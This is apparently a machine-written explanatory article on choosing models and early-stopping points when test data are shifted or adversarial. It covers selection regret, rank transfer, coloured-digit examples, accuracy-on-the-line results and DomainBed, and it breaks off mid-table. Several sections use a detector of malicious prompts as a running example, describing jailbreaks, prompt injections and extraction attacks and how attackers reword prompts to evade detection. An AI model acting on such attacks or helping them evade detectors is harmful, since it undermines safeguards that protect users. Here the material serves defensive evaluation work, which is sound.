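# Model selection and early stopping without a reliable validation set under shifted or adversarial test distributions

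## What a validation set does, and what a shifted test changes

Model selection means choosing one of several trained models, which may differ in settings, in architecture, or only in training time. Practitioners usually score each model on labelled examples kept out of training, called the validation set, and keep the one with the best score. Early stopping uses the same score to decide how long to train. When the score stops improving, the practitioner ends training or goes back to an earlier copy of the model.

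Both practices assume that the validation examples resemble those the model will receive in use. This assumption often fails, as when a diagnostic system developed on one hospital's scans is used at another, or when a filter for malicious messages receives a kind of attack that did not exist when its developers collected their data. Developers must then choose the model or stopping point by other means, such as labelled data from other settings, unlabelled inputs from the new one, signals from the training run itself, or a training length fixed in advance. Each of these requires its own assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

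### Training, validation and test data

Supervised learning starts from labelled examples, each a pair of an input x and its correct output y. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest one for classification is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, writes L(h) for the expected loss of a model h, which is its average loss over all the new examples the data distribution could produce. Nobody can observe L(h) directly, so it has to be estimated by the average loss on a finite sample.

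A model's score on its training examples is a poor guide to how well it will do on new data, because a model that had memorised them would score perfectly. Practitioners therefore split their labelled data three ways. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model does.

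Training usually makes many passes over the training set, each called an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) save one checkpoint per epoch, so a run of E epochs yields E candidate models. Varying the hyperparameters yields more candidates. These are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which scales each parameter update. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) counts choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints and architecture variants as model selection.

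The selection rule is the same for all of them. Given candidates h1, …, hK and a validation set of n examples, we compute V(hk), the average loss of hk on those examples, and keep the candidate with the lowest V. Some practitioners rank by a different score. Apicella and colleagues distinguish the training loss, the criterion that ranks checkpoints on the validation set, and the metric that ultimately matters, such as accuracy. These can rank checkpoints differently even when the data do not shift.

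### Three forms of early stopping

The simplest approach is to train for a number of epochs chosen in advance and keep the last checkpoint. This needs no validation data during the run. Some software defaults to this without warning. For example, *path_boost* (2026), a Python package that builds predictors in small successive steps, runs the full number of iterations if the user supplies no evaluation set, whatever stopping rule they asked for.

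One can instead train for the full length, save every checkpoint, and then keep the one with the best validation score. Apicella and colleagues call this post-hoc checkpoint selection. Its drawback is computing time, because every epoch has to run, including those long after the best one.

Stopping during the run avoids that. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998) describes the textbook procedure: hold back about a third of the training data, measure the error on it every fifth epoch or so, stop as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, and use the weights from that previous check. Real validation curves are too bumpy for this. One curve in the paper has sixteen local minima before about epoch 400, when severe overfitting sets in and the model increasingly fits accidents of the training sample. The curve's lowest point is at epoch 205, long after a first deep dip at epoch 45.

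Practitioners therefore set a patience T, end training after T consecutive epochs without improvement on the best score so far, and keep the best checkpoint. Suppose the validation error over six epochs is 0.30, 0.24, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.19. With T = 2, training ends after epoch 5 and the checkpoint from epoch 3 is kept. With T = 3, training would continue to epoch 6 and reach the lower error of 0.19. According to the *path_boost* documentation, patience values of 20 to 50 are more likely to find the best model but require more iterations.

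When T equals the full length of the run, training never stops early, and the result is the same as choosing a checkpoint afterwards. For any smaller T, as Apicella and colleagues point out, the validation score both ranks the checkpoints and determines how many there are to rank. A misleading score can therefore favour the wrong checkpoint, and it can also end the run before training produces the right one.

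### Why the rule works when nothing shifts

For a model fixed before anyone looks at the validation set, V(h) is an unbiased estimate of L(h). If a model is chosen because it had the best validation score, that score is too good on average, and an unbiased estimate for the model needs fresh data. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck. A "test set" becomes a validation set once somebody uses it to decide between two methods.

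The luck has a limit, though. For losses between 0 and 1, Seldin proves that with probability at least 1 − δ all K candidates satisfy, at the same time,

L(h) ≤ V(h) + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n independent draws strays from its expectation, and adds up the failure probabilities of the K candidates. Replacing K with 2K makes the bound hold in both directions. Let ε be this margin. The chosen model's expected loss is at most ε above its validation loss. Its validation loss is no higher than that of the candidate with the lowest expected loss, whose validation loss is at most ε above its expected loss. The chosen model's expected loss is therefore at most 2ε above the lowest among the candidates.

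With 100 candidates, 10,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.02, so the selected candidate's error is at most about four percentage points higher than the best candidate's. Because ε depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, increasing that number to 10,000 raises ε to just 0.025.

All of this requires the validation examples and the new examples to come from the same distribution. The source distribution is the one behind the training data, and usually behind the validation data too. The target distribution is the one on which the model will be tested or used. If the two differ, V(h) is still a good estimate of the loss on the source distribution, but the loss on the target distribution is the one that matters. A larger validation set does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the source loss more precise.

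*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes a dataset of cats and dogs with a few white dogs and no white cats, from which a model learns the rule that white means dog. Hanada says the validation error starts to rise when the model begins to learn such features, and early stopping catches it. That seems right if white cats are missing only from the training split, by chance. But if the whole dataset has no white cats, the validation set has none either, and the rule is never wrong there. Learning the rule should then not raise the validation error and may well lower it.

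A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source distribution but not in the target distribution. Source validation, which selects models by their score on held-out source data, cannot penalise a model for relying on a shortcut. It may still pick a good model, because selection requires only the right order of the candidates, not their exact losses. Two measures of how well this works are rank transfer, which is the rank correlation between validation and target losses, and selection regret, which is the chosen model's target loss minus the best candidate's.

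### Kinds of shift

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. Together they determine the distribution of labelled examples, and either can change.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a given image stays the same.

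In **concept shift**, the relation between input and label changes. Suppose a company lets its chatbot answer questions about drug doses, then introduces a policy that forbids medical advice. Users keep asking the same questions, but the correct label changes from allowed to forbidden. If P(x) stays exactly the same, nobody can detect the change from the inputs alone. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) calls it "invisible in principle, however harmful".

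The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift becomes unclear when the new inputs are unlike anything in the source data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates covariate shift with a model trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of them. If drawings could never occur in the source distribution, that distribution has no P(y | x) for drawings to compare with the target's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in such cases and proposes a replacement.

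**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the mix of groups. In the definition that *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) uses, the distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays fixed and only the groups' shares differ. A model's overall loss is then the average of its group losses, weighted by those shares. Take two candidate classifiers for English and non-English text:

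| | Error on English | Error on other languages | Overall, 5% other | Overall, 50% other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Candidate B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | 7.5% |

Candidate A has the lower error on a validation set with 5 per cent non-English text, but candidate B does once the share passes about 13 per cent. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of a shift on a model's loss depends on how far the group shares move, how much the model's losses differ between groups, and whether the move is towards the harder groups. Candidate B's error rises less as the non-English share grows because its error rates on the two groups are closer together.

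Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the classes, though surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) list it separately. A harder case is a group that is missing from training. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, divides data into domains, such as satellite images from one region, and uses the term "domain generalization" only for tests on domains absent from the training data.

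In **adversarial shift**, someone chooses the inputs to cause errors. Hanada mentions custom-made glasses that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for another person. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists adversarial perturbations as an example of covariate shift, which is formally correct because the inputs change and their correct labels do not. An attacker who can probe the deployed model looks for that model's weaknesses, so in model selection each candidate would face its own target distribution. Clean data, without the attack, may then be a poor guide to robust error, the error rate on inputs that a specified attack has altered.

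Seldin also points out that acting on predictions can make them false, as when a system predicts congestion on a network link and the operator reroutes traffic in response. The guarantees above do not cover a model whose use changes the data it receives.

### A detector of malicious prompts

All of these shifts can affect a detector that reads each input to a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and labels it malicious or benign. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, distinguishes four families of malicious input:

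- harmful requests, which ask outright for restricted content;
- jailbreaks, which try to get past the model's safety measures through role play or other framing;
- prompt injections, which carry instructions meant to hijack the model, sometimes inside an email or document that it processes;
- extraction attacks, which try to draw out hidden system information.

Developers train the detector on the attacks they know, but its users will face others. A new phrasing of a known attack is a covariate shift, and a month with more injections and fewer jailbreaks is a subpopulation shift. If the operator redefines what counts as harmful, that is a concept shift. An attacker who rewrites a prompt until the detector passes it causes an adversarial shift.

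Developers usually build such a detector by pooling public datasets and taking training and test prompts from the same ones. Fomin objects that the detector may then recognise datasets instead of attacks. In Fomin's collection, six datasets are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign, and six contain both. A detector could take the shortcut of treating anything formatted like WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, as malicious and anything formatted like the Enron emails as benign. It would still score well on a validation set from the same datasets.

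Researchers simulate unseen attacks by withholding some known ones. Fomin leaves out one dataset at a time, trains on the others and tests on the one left out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) excludes one attack family from training and validation and splits the remaining families 80/20 between the two. Its validation set contains only familiar families, as a real developer's would. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three public collections and tests on others. One of its test sets mixes injections with harmless prompts that look like attacks, so it measures false alarms as well as misses.

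### What a practitioner may have

The selection methods a developer can use depend on the data available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and that like any learning problem it needs assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. The table is ordered from the most direct information about the target to the least.

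| Data at hand | For the prompt detector | Basis for selection | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled target data | Labelled examples of the hidden attack | Loss on the target itself | The sample is representative |
| Labelled data from several other domains | Several known attack families or datasets | Loss on a domain kept out of training | The target differs from the known domains much as they differ from one another |
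| Unlabelled target inputs | A log of recent prompts without labels | The candidates' outputs on those inputs | The outputs reflect the errors, which an unseen concept shift can prevent |
| Source data only | The known attacks, with no useful division into domains | Source validation, signals from the training run, or a fixed length | The order of the candidates, or a good training length, carries over to the target |

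Selection with labelled target data is called oracle selection when the target is supposed to be unknown. Researchers use it to measure what was attainable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask those who report it to label it as such and to limit access to the test domain, because anyone with free access could train on the target data. A developer who does have a few labelled examples of the new attack is in a much better position, and can use them as an ordinary, if small, validation set.

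The order of the two middle rows is less certain. Labels from other domains show how well the candidates handle a change of domain, though perhaps not the change they will face at test time. Unlabelled inputs come from the right distribution but do not show which answers are wrong. Many practitioners have both. For example, the operator of a running detector has its old training sets and a stream of new prompts. That stream does not exist before deployment, and it cannot include examples of an attack that nobody has invented yet.

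## When a mismatched validation set still picks the right model

Validation scores can be poor estimates of target loss and still identify the best model, because selection requires only that the candidates be ranked correctly. For example, if every candidate's error is 20 percentage points higher on the target distribution than on the validation set, the candidate with the lowest validation error is still the best one.

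### Selection regret and rank transfer

Write S(h) for the expected loss of a model h on the source distribution and T(h) for its expected loss on the target. Let ĥ be the model that validation selects and h* the candidate with the lowest target loss. In these terms, selection regret is

R = T(ĥ) − T(h*).

Like oracle selection, computing it requires labelled target data.

A short calculation shows which shifts cause regret. Call D(h) = T(h) − S(h) the penalty that the shift imposes on model h. Then

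R = [S(ĥ) − S(h*)] + [D(ĥ) − D(h*)].

With a large validation set, ĥ has the lowest source loss, so the first bracket is zero or negative and regret is at most the difference between the two models' penalties. If every candidate has a penalty of 20 points, there is no regret, and if one has a penalty of 2 points and another 12, regret is at most 10 points. A small validation set can increase regret by as much as 2ε, where ε is the sampling margin from the previous section.

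Rank transfer describes the whole list of candidates. Researchers usually measure it with Spearman's correlation, which replaces each loss by its rank. If d is the difference between a candidate's rank in validation and its rank on the target, and there are K candidates without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)).

A ρ of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Rank transfer is an imperfect guide to regret because selection depends mostly on the top of the list. If validation's first choice among ten candidates is the worst on the target, but the other nine keep their order, ρ is still 0.45. If all the candidates have nearly the same target loss, regret is small even when ρ is zero. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, computes the correlation only over the ten checkpoints with the highest validation scores for each training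 algorithm, since a developer would choose among those.

Both measures also depend on the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares checkpoints by F1 score, a measure of correct classification, and by perplexity, which is high when a model gives little probability to the correct output. On source data, F1 and perplexity agreed closely (correlation −0.94). On shifted data, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident, including where it was wrong. Selecting by perplexity would therefore give a different regret from selecting by accuracy on the same data.

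### Coloured digits

A standard example uses images of handwritten digits tinted in one of two colours. The task is to tell whether the digit is below five. Researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that identifies every digit correctly from its shape is right 75% of the time. They then choose the colours to match the label at a different rate in each domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes the usual three domains, where colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time.

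Take the first two as equally large source domains and the last as the target, and compare a model that uses only shape with one that uses only colour:

| | Accuracy of shape model | Accuracy of colour model |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain with 90% colour agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Source domain with 80% colour agreement | 75% | 80% |
| Source validation, both domains pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Target | 75% | 10% |

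The colour model scores 10 points higher than the shape model on the source validation set but 65 points lower on the target, so selecting it gives a regret of 65 points. The shift lowers the colour model's score by 75 points and leaves the shape model's unchanged. Subtracting the colour model's 10-point lead from its 75-point drop gives the 65.

A larger validation set would only confirm the wrong choice, and adding a model that uses both features would not help. In the pooled source data, the odds are 5.7 to 1 (0.85 to 0.15) for the label indicated by colour and only 3 to 1 for the label indicated by shape, so the most accurate model on the source follows colour whenever the two disagree. Source validation correctly measures accuracy on the source, but the same tinted digit has different label probabilities in the target, which is a concept shift.

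The shortcut causes regret only if it weakens enough in the target, but it need not reverse. If colour agrees with the label in a fraction c of target examples, the colour model's accuracy there is c, and regret is 75% − c whenever c is below 75%. At c = 78%, the colour model loses 7 points of accuracy but is still the right choice. At c = 50%, where colour carries no information, regret is 25 points. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition for benchmarks, requiring the non-causal correlation to reverse or become sufficiently weak in the target.

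Holding out one of the source domains does not solve the problem either. If the developer trains on the domain with 90% agreement and validates on the one with 80%, colour still predicts the label better, by 80% to 75%. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) observed this with trained networks in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source domain. Ordinary training did better on each of the three source domains when it was held out, but the invariant method did better in the worst case over all target domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also include coloured digits in DomainBed, their benchmark for such methods.

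### The two-targets argument

One might hope that some cleverer rule than source validation would avoid this. A simple argument shows that no rule can do so for every target. Take two candidates, A and B, and assume the following:

1. The selection rule uses only the data available before deployment. It may use them in any way, and it may make random choices.
2. Two target distributions are both compatible with those data, meaning that the developer would be equally likely to have collected the same data whichever of them the model will face.
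3. On one of these targets A's loss is lower than B's by at least g, and on the other B's loss is lower than A's by at least g.

Let p be the probability that the rule picks A. The available data do not depend on the target, so p is the same for both targets. On the target where A is better, the rule picks B with probability 1 − p, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p)g. On the target where B is better, its expected regret is at least pg. These bounds sum to g, so at least one is g/2 or more. If both gaps are exactly g, choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected regret of g/2 on each target, and no rule has a lower worst-case expected regret.

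In the coloured digits example, the colour model is 10 points better on a target that resembles the pooled source, and the shape model is 65 points better on the reversed domain. With g = 10, the argument gives an expected regret of at least 5 points on one of these targets. Using both gaps gives a higher bound. A rule that picks the shape model with probability q has an expected regret of 10q points on the source-like target and 65(1 − q) on the reversed one. These are equal at q = 0.87, where both are 8.7 points, and no rule can guarantee less. Always picking the shape model limits regret to 10 points. Selecting by source validation always gives the colour model, whose regret can reach 65 points.

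A few labelled target examples would be enough to rule out one of the targets. Unlabelled inputs would help too, since colour and shape point to the same label in 67.5% of source images but in only 30% of images from the reversed domain. A developer who saw the lower figure would know that the distribution had changed. But swapping all the labels in the reversed domain produces another target with the same images, in which colour is right 90% of the time and shape only 25%. Unlabelled images cannot distinguish these two targets, however many there are, so the developer has to assume that shape stays reliable.

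The argument concerns the worse of the two targets, so it holds even if they are not equally plausible. But a developer may care more about expected regret. If the reversed domain has probability r, picking the colour model has an expected regret of 65r points, and picking the shape model has 10(1 − r). The colour model has the lower expected regret when r is below 2/15, or about 13%. A developer with good reason to think reversals are rarer than that should follow source validation.

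The objection is sound, but the value of r has to come from outside the data. By assumption, the available data are equally likely under both targets, so they give no reason to revise r. Ye and colleagues likewise call it "unrealistic" to judge performance on unknown domains without an assumption about them. They assume that features which are stable across the source domains remain stable across the target domains.

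The objection is weaker against an adversary who can probe the deployed model, because r then depends on which model the developer chose. If a malicious-prompt detector relies on the typical wording of known jailbreaks, attackers have a reason to change the wording. A low frequency of reversal in the past would be weak evidence of what they will do next.

### Accuracy on the line

When nobody chooses the shift to cause errors, past experience is useful evidence about r. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the largest early collection in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on a target dataset against its accuracy on held-out source data.

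Before plotting, they applied the probit transform, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The transform does not change the order of the models, but it makes the pattern much closer to a straight line. The quality of the fit is R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for:

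| Source | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another image collection | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
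| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from new camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

The lines usually lay below the diagonal, so target accuracy was lower than source accuracy even when source accuracy predicted it almost perfectly. In this case, validation on source data underestimates the target loss but still ranks the models correctly.

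The result also holds as training progresses. Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 and found that the checkpoints stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. Changing the model's size, its regularisation or the optimiser's settings also moved models along the line. They found the same for several other shifts, including fog and the satellite images. For shifts of this kind, a developer can use source validation to decide when to stop training and expect a checkpoint close to the best one for the target.

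It is harder to say how close the selected model is to the best one. R² is high partly because the models cover a wide range of accuracies. A line can fit that whole range very well and still leave the order of the top few models uncertain, and a developer usually has to choose among those few.

The fit was poor or absent for some shifts. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the source data scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced it. In such a case, source validation rules out the bad models but is almost no help in choosing among those with high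 source accuracy.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α, moves the centres by an amount β in a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

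|Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The random part of the shift therefore hardly affects the classifier, and the rest follows a single line for all classifiers. With d = 100,000, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the deviation is at most about 0.004.

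The proof requires the shift's direction to be independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the relationship can be highly non-linear, so the theory doesn't support using source validation under attack. The relationship can also stop being linear if the noise and the data have different covariances. When Miller and colleagues replaced the even noise in the last row of the table with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

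### When the order reverses

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The paper points out that in such cases, a study that selects models by source performance leaves out the ones that do best on the target, and so cannot reveal that the relationship has reversed.

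In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify sufficient conditions for a reversal. The training data contain wrong labels, the models train until they have memorised them, and the inputs contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. A model cannot fit a wrong label by using the features that determine the right one, so it gives weight to nuisance features instead. These weights may do little harm on the source, but they lower accuracy on a target where the nuisance features have shifted in an unfavourable direction.

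For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound. Let m be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, σ the spread of the shift, and C the largest margin by which the classifier assigns an input to the positive class. If C is at most τγm, the shift changes the classification of any such input with probability at least

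1 − exp( −m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²) ).

This probability rises with the number of nuisance features, and more training data can also increase it. A larger dataset improves source accuracy, but at a fixed rate of label errors it also contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and noisy labels, source accuracy rose and target accuracy fell as the dataset grew.

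Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 image models on satellite photographs in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. Among models that fitted every training label, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy when random label noise was added at a rate of 0.5. Without label noise, the relationship was positive despite the regional shortcut. It was also positive, though weaker, for models that did not fully fit the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size. On coloured digits, the relationship was likewise positive at low label noise and negative at high noise.

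This is encouraging for early stopping because source validation appears more trustworthy when training ends before the model memorises label errors. But the noise in the satellite experiment was extreme, and few developers would knowingly use such data. Avoiding memorisation also doesn't protect against a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses in the test data. In the worked example, validation still selects the colour model even though it memorises nothing.

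### How common reversal is

Most standard benchmarks show a positive relationship between source and target accuracy, but they may be a biased sample. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a 2025 paper by Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors, argues that many of them leave out the shifts in shortcuts that would hurt accuracy. If so, their results make source validation look safer than it is for a developer whose model relies on shortcuts that will fail.

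Source and target accuracy can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for target examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. In one experiment, they took 1,800 models trained to detect abnormal chest X-rays in four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over the whole target set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the set. Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest region.

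The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a collection of online comments and a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of PACS, a benchmark that tests object recognition on sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the search and the final test to check that the subsets were not accidents of particular models. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Because the subsets come from a search for bad cases, their sizes do not measure how often a real target will resemble them. Still, a hospital whose patients resembled such a subset could not rely on the overall correlation.

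Recent results from biology and chemistry also vary with the kind of shift. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured rank transfers of 0.44 to 0.77 for predicting properties of molecules and about zero for two protein tasks. *Beyond Random Splits* (2026) compares model architectures that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Two tests on chemically unfamiliar drugs ranked the architectures almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.895. When both the drug and the protein were unfamiliar, the order largely reversed, with correlations of −0.727 and −0.769 against the first two tests. These correlations compare shifted test sets with each other, so they do not measure how well source validation works, but they do count against treating success under one shift as evidence about another.

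*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for fine-tuned language models. Models that do better on their training domain tend to do better elsewhere, and this alone makes results on different shifted test sets look consistent. After controlling for training-domain performance, the paper finds that correlations between shifted test sets can be positive or negative. Validation on the training domain may therefore identify models that are stronger in general, but not which of two equally strong models will do better on a particular target.

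A validation set can lead to a poor choice without reversing the order of the models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used average accuracy over the groups in the validation data to tune methods for removing shortcuts. In one experiment on photographs of faces, the validation score peaked with a hyperparameter at 1, but the test score peaked at 6. The smallest groups had very few validation examples, and in a long search some model may classify two such examples correctly by luck. More validation examples from those groups would reduce this error but would not help with the coloured digits.

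### Two recent studies of checkpoint choice

Two recent studies measured directly what is lost by choosing a checkpoint on source validation data. Their results differ greatly.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained a language model with 130 million parameters to detect unsafe prompts, saving a checkpoint every half epoch. To check whether choosing a checkpoint with the test set had inflated their results, they compared two F1 scores on each of six test sets: that of the checkpoint selected using the validation set and that of the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags.

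| Test set | F1 of validation's choice | Gain from choosing on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same sources as the training data | 0.962 | 0.0000 |
| Jailbreaks from held-out sources | 0.985 | 0.0002 |
| Jailbreaks disguised with altered characters | 0.929 | 0.0010 |
| Hate speech | 0.799 | 0.0042 |
| Personal information | 0.978 | 0.0081 |
| Toxic text | 0.288 | 0.0188 |

Selecting checkpoints by validation never lowered F1 by more than 0.019. This is encouraging, but the two test sets with shifted jailbreaks provide less evidence than they seem to. On the held-out sources, 97% of the prompts are malicious, so a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.985. Another checkpoint from the same run scored 0.981 there while wrongly flagging 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. F1 on this set therefore hardly distinguishes a good checkpoint from a useless one. The disguised jailbreaks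 are a limited test of shift because the training data already included prompts disguised in the same way.

The largest loss was on toxic text, which the model had learned in an earlier phase of training. The later phase, on jailbreaks, improved its jailbreak scores but partly overwrote what it had learned about toxic text. The best training length therefore differed between tasks, so no single checkpoint could suit them all. As a compromise, Majhi and colleagues kept an earlier checkpoint than the one validation selected.

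*What Does LOL Measure?* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports much larger differences in low-light image enhancement, where a model turns a dark photograph into a well-lit one. The label is a photograph of the same scene in normal light, and the score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which rises as the squared difference between output and label falls. Srinivasan trained a small network for 20,000 iterations, held out 50 training pairs for validation, and scored the model every 1,000 iterations.

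On the LOL-v1 benchmark, choosing the checkpoint by test score instead of validation score gained only 0.08 to 0.16 dB in three runs. On LOLv2-Real, it gained 0.92 dB in one run and 2.03 dB in another. For a single image, the LOLv2-Real gains correspond to about 19% and 37% lower squared error. In those two runs, the checkpoints with the best validation scores were at 10,000 and 11,000 iterations. The checkpoint with the best test score was at 2,000 iterations both times, although its validation score was about 3 dB below the best.

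The early checkpoint scored higher because its output was still too dark. The LOLv2-Real test set is the dataset's last 100 images by number, and their labels are 14% darker than the training labels, while the dark inputs show no comparable difference. A network that has not yet learned to brighten images enough therefore comes closer to the test labels than one that has learned the training labels well. Seven existing models that had never trained on normal-light labels also scored 2.4 to 5.5 dB higher on this test set than on the training set. In the same two runs, adjusting the output's overall brightness and saturation to fit the test labels gained 1.53 and 2.21 dB, more than the early checkpoint did.

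Source validation had a selection regret of 0.92 and 2.03 dB on this target. That regret may not matter to a developer, because the early checkpoint was no better at enhancing photographs, and its advantage would disappear on a test set with brighter labels. Srinivasan used one architecture and five runs, and presents the experiment as a demonstration of how such a failure happens, without estimating how common it is. The shift penalised late checkpoints more than early ones because output brightness changed during training and the test labels differed in brightness from the training labels. A shift in something that all the checkpoints handle equally well would not have changed their ranking.

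## Validating on held-out domains, attack types and groups

Developers whose labelled data come from several hospitals, cameras or attack datasets can keep one of these domains out of training and score candidate models on it. Unlike source validation, this held-out-domain validation can penalise a model that relies on a shortcut, if the shortcut fails in the held-out domain. The two best-known benchmarks led to different conclusions about whether it selects better models.

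### Three selection procedures in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran every comparison in DomainBed under three selection procedures. Suppose a dataset has four domains and we hold out one as the target, leaving three sources.

For source validation, they split each source domain 80/20, trained on the larger parts and pooled the smaller parts into one validation set. They trained one network per hyperparameter setting and kept the one with the highest accuracy on this set. This assumes that target examples are distributed similarly to source examples.

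For leave-one-domain-out validation, they trained three networks per setting, each on two of the three sources, and scored each network on the remaining source. They averaged the three accuracies and used the setting with the highest average to train a new network on all three sources. With 20 settings, this requires training 61 networks, compared with 20 for source validation. The method assumes that the source domains and the target are all drawn from one distribution over domains, and that the developer wants high average accuracy over that distribution. Hospitals in one health system might roughly satisfy the first assumption, but an attack designed in response to the detector would not.

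For oracle selection, they scored the candidates on labelled examples from the hidden domain. They allowed only one query per setting, 20 in all, to limit what selection could learn about that domain. They also trained every network for the same number of steps and considered only the final checkpoint, which ruled out early stopping on the hidden domain. Oracle results can therefore be too high, because selection used the hidden domain, or too low, because it had fewer candidates to choose from.

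The study covered seven image datasets and nine training algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn, drew 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden domain, and repeated everything three times with new random choices. They trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives target accuracy in per cent for plain training, which minimises the average loss over all source examples. All DomainBed figures here are from the first version of the paper because the published version tests more algorithms.

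| Dataset | Source validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
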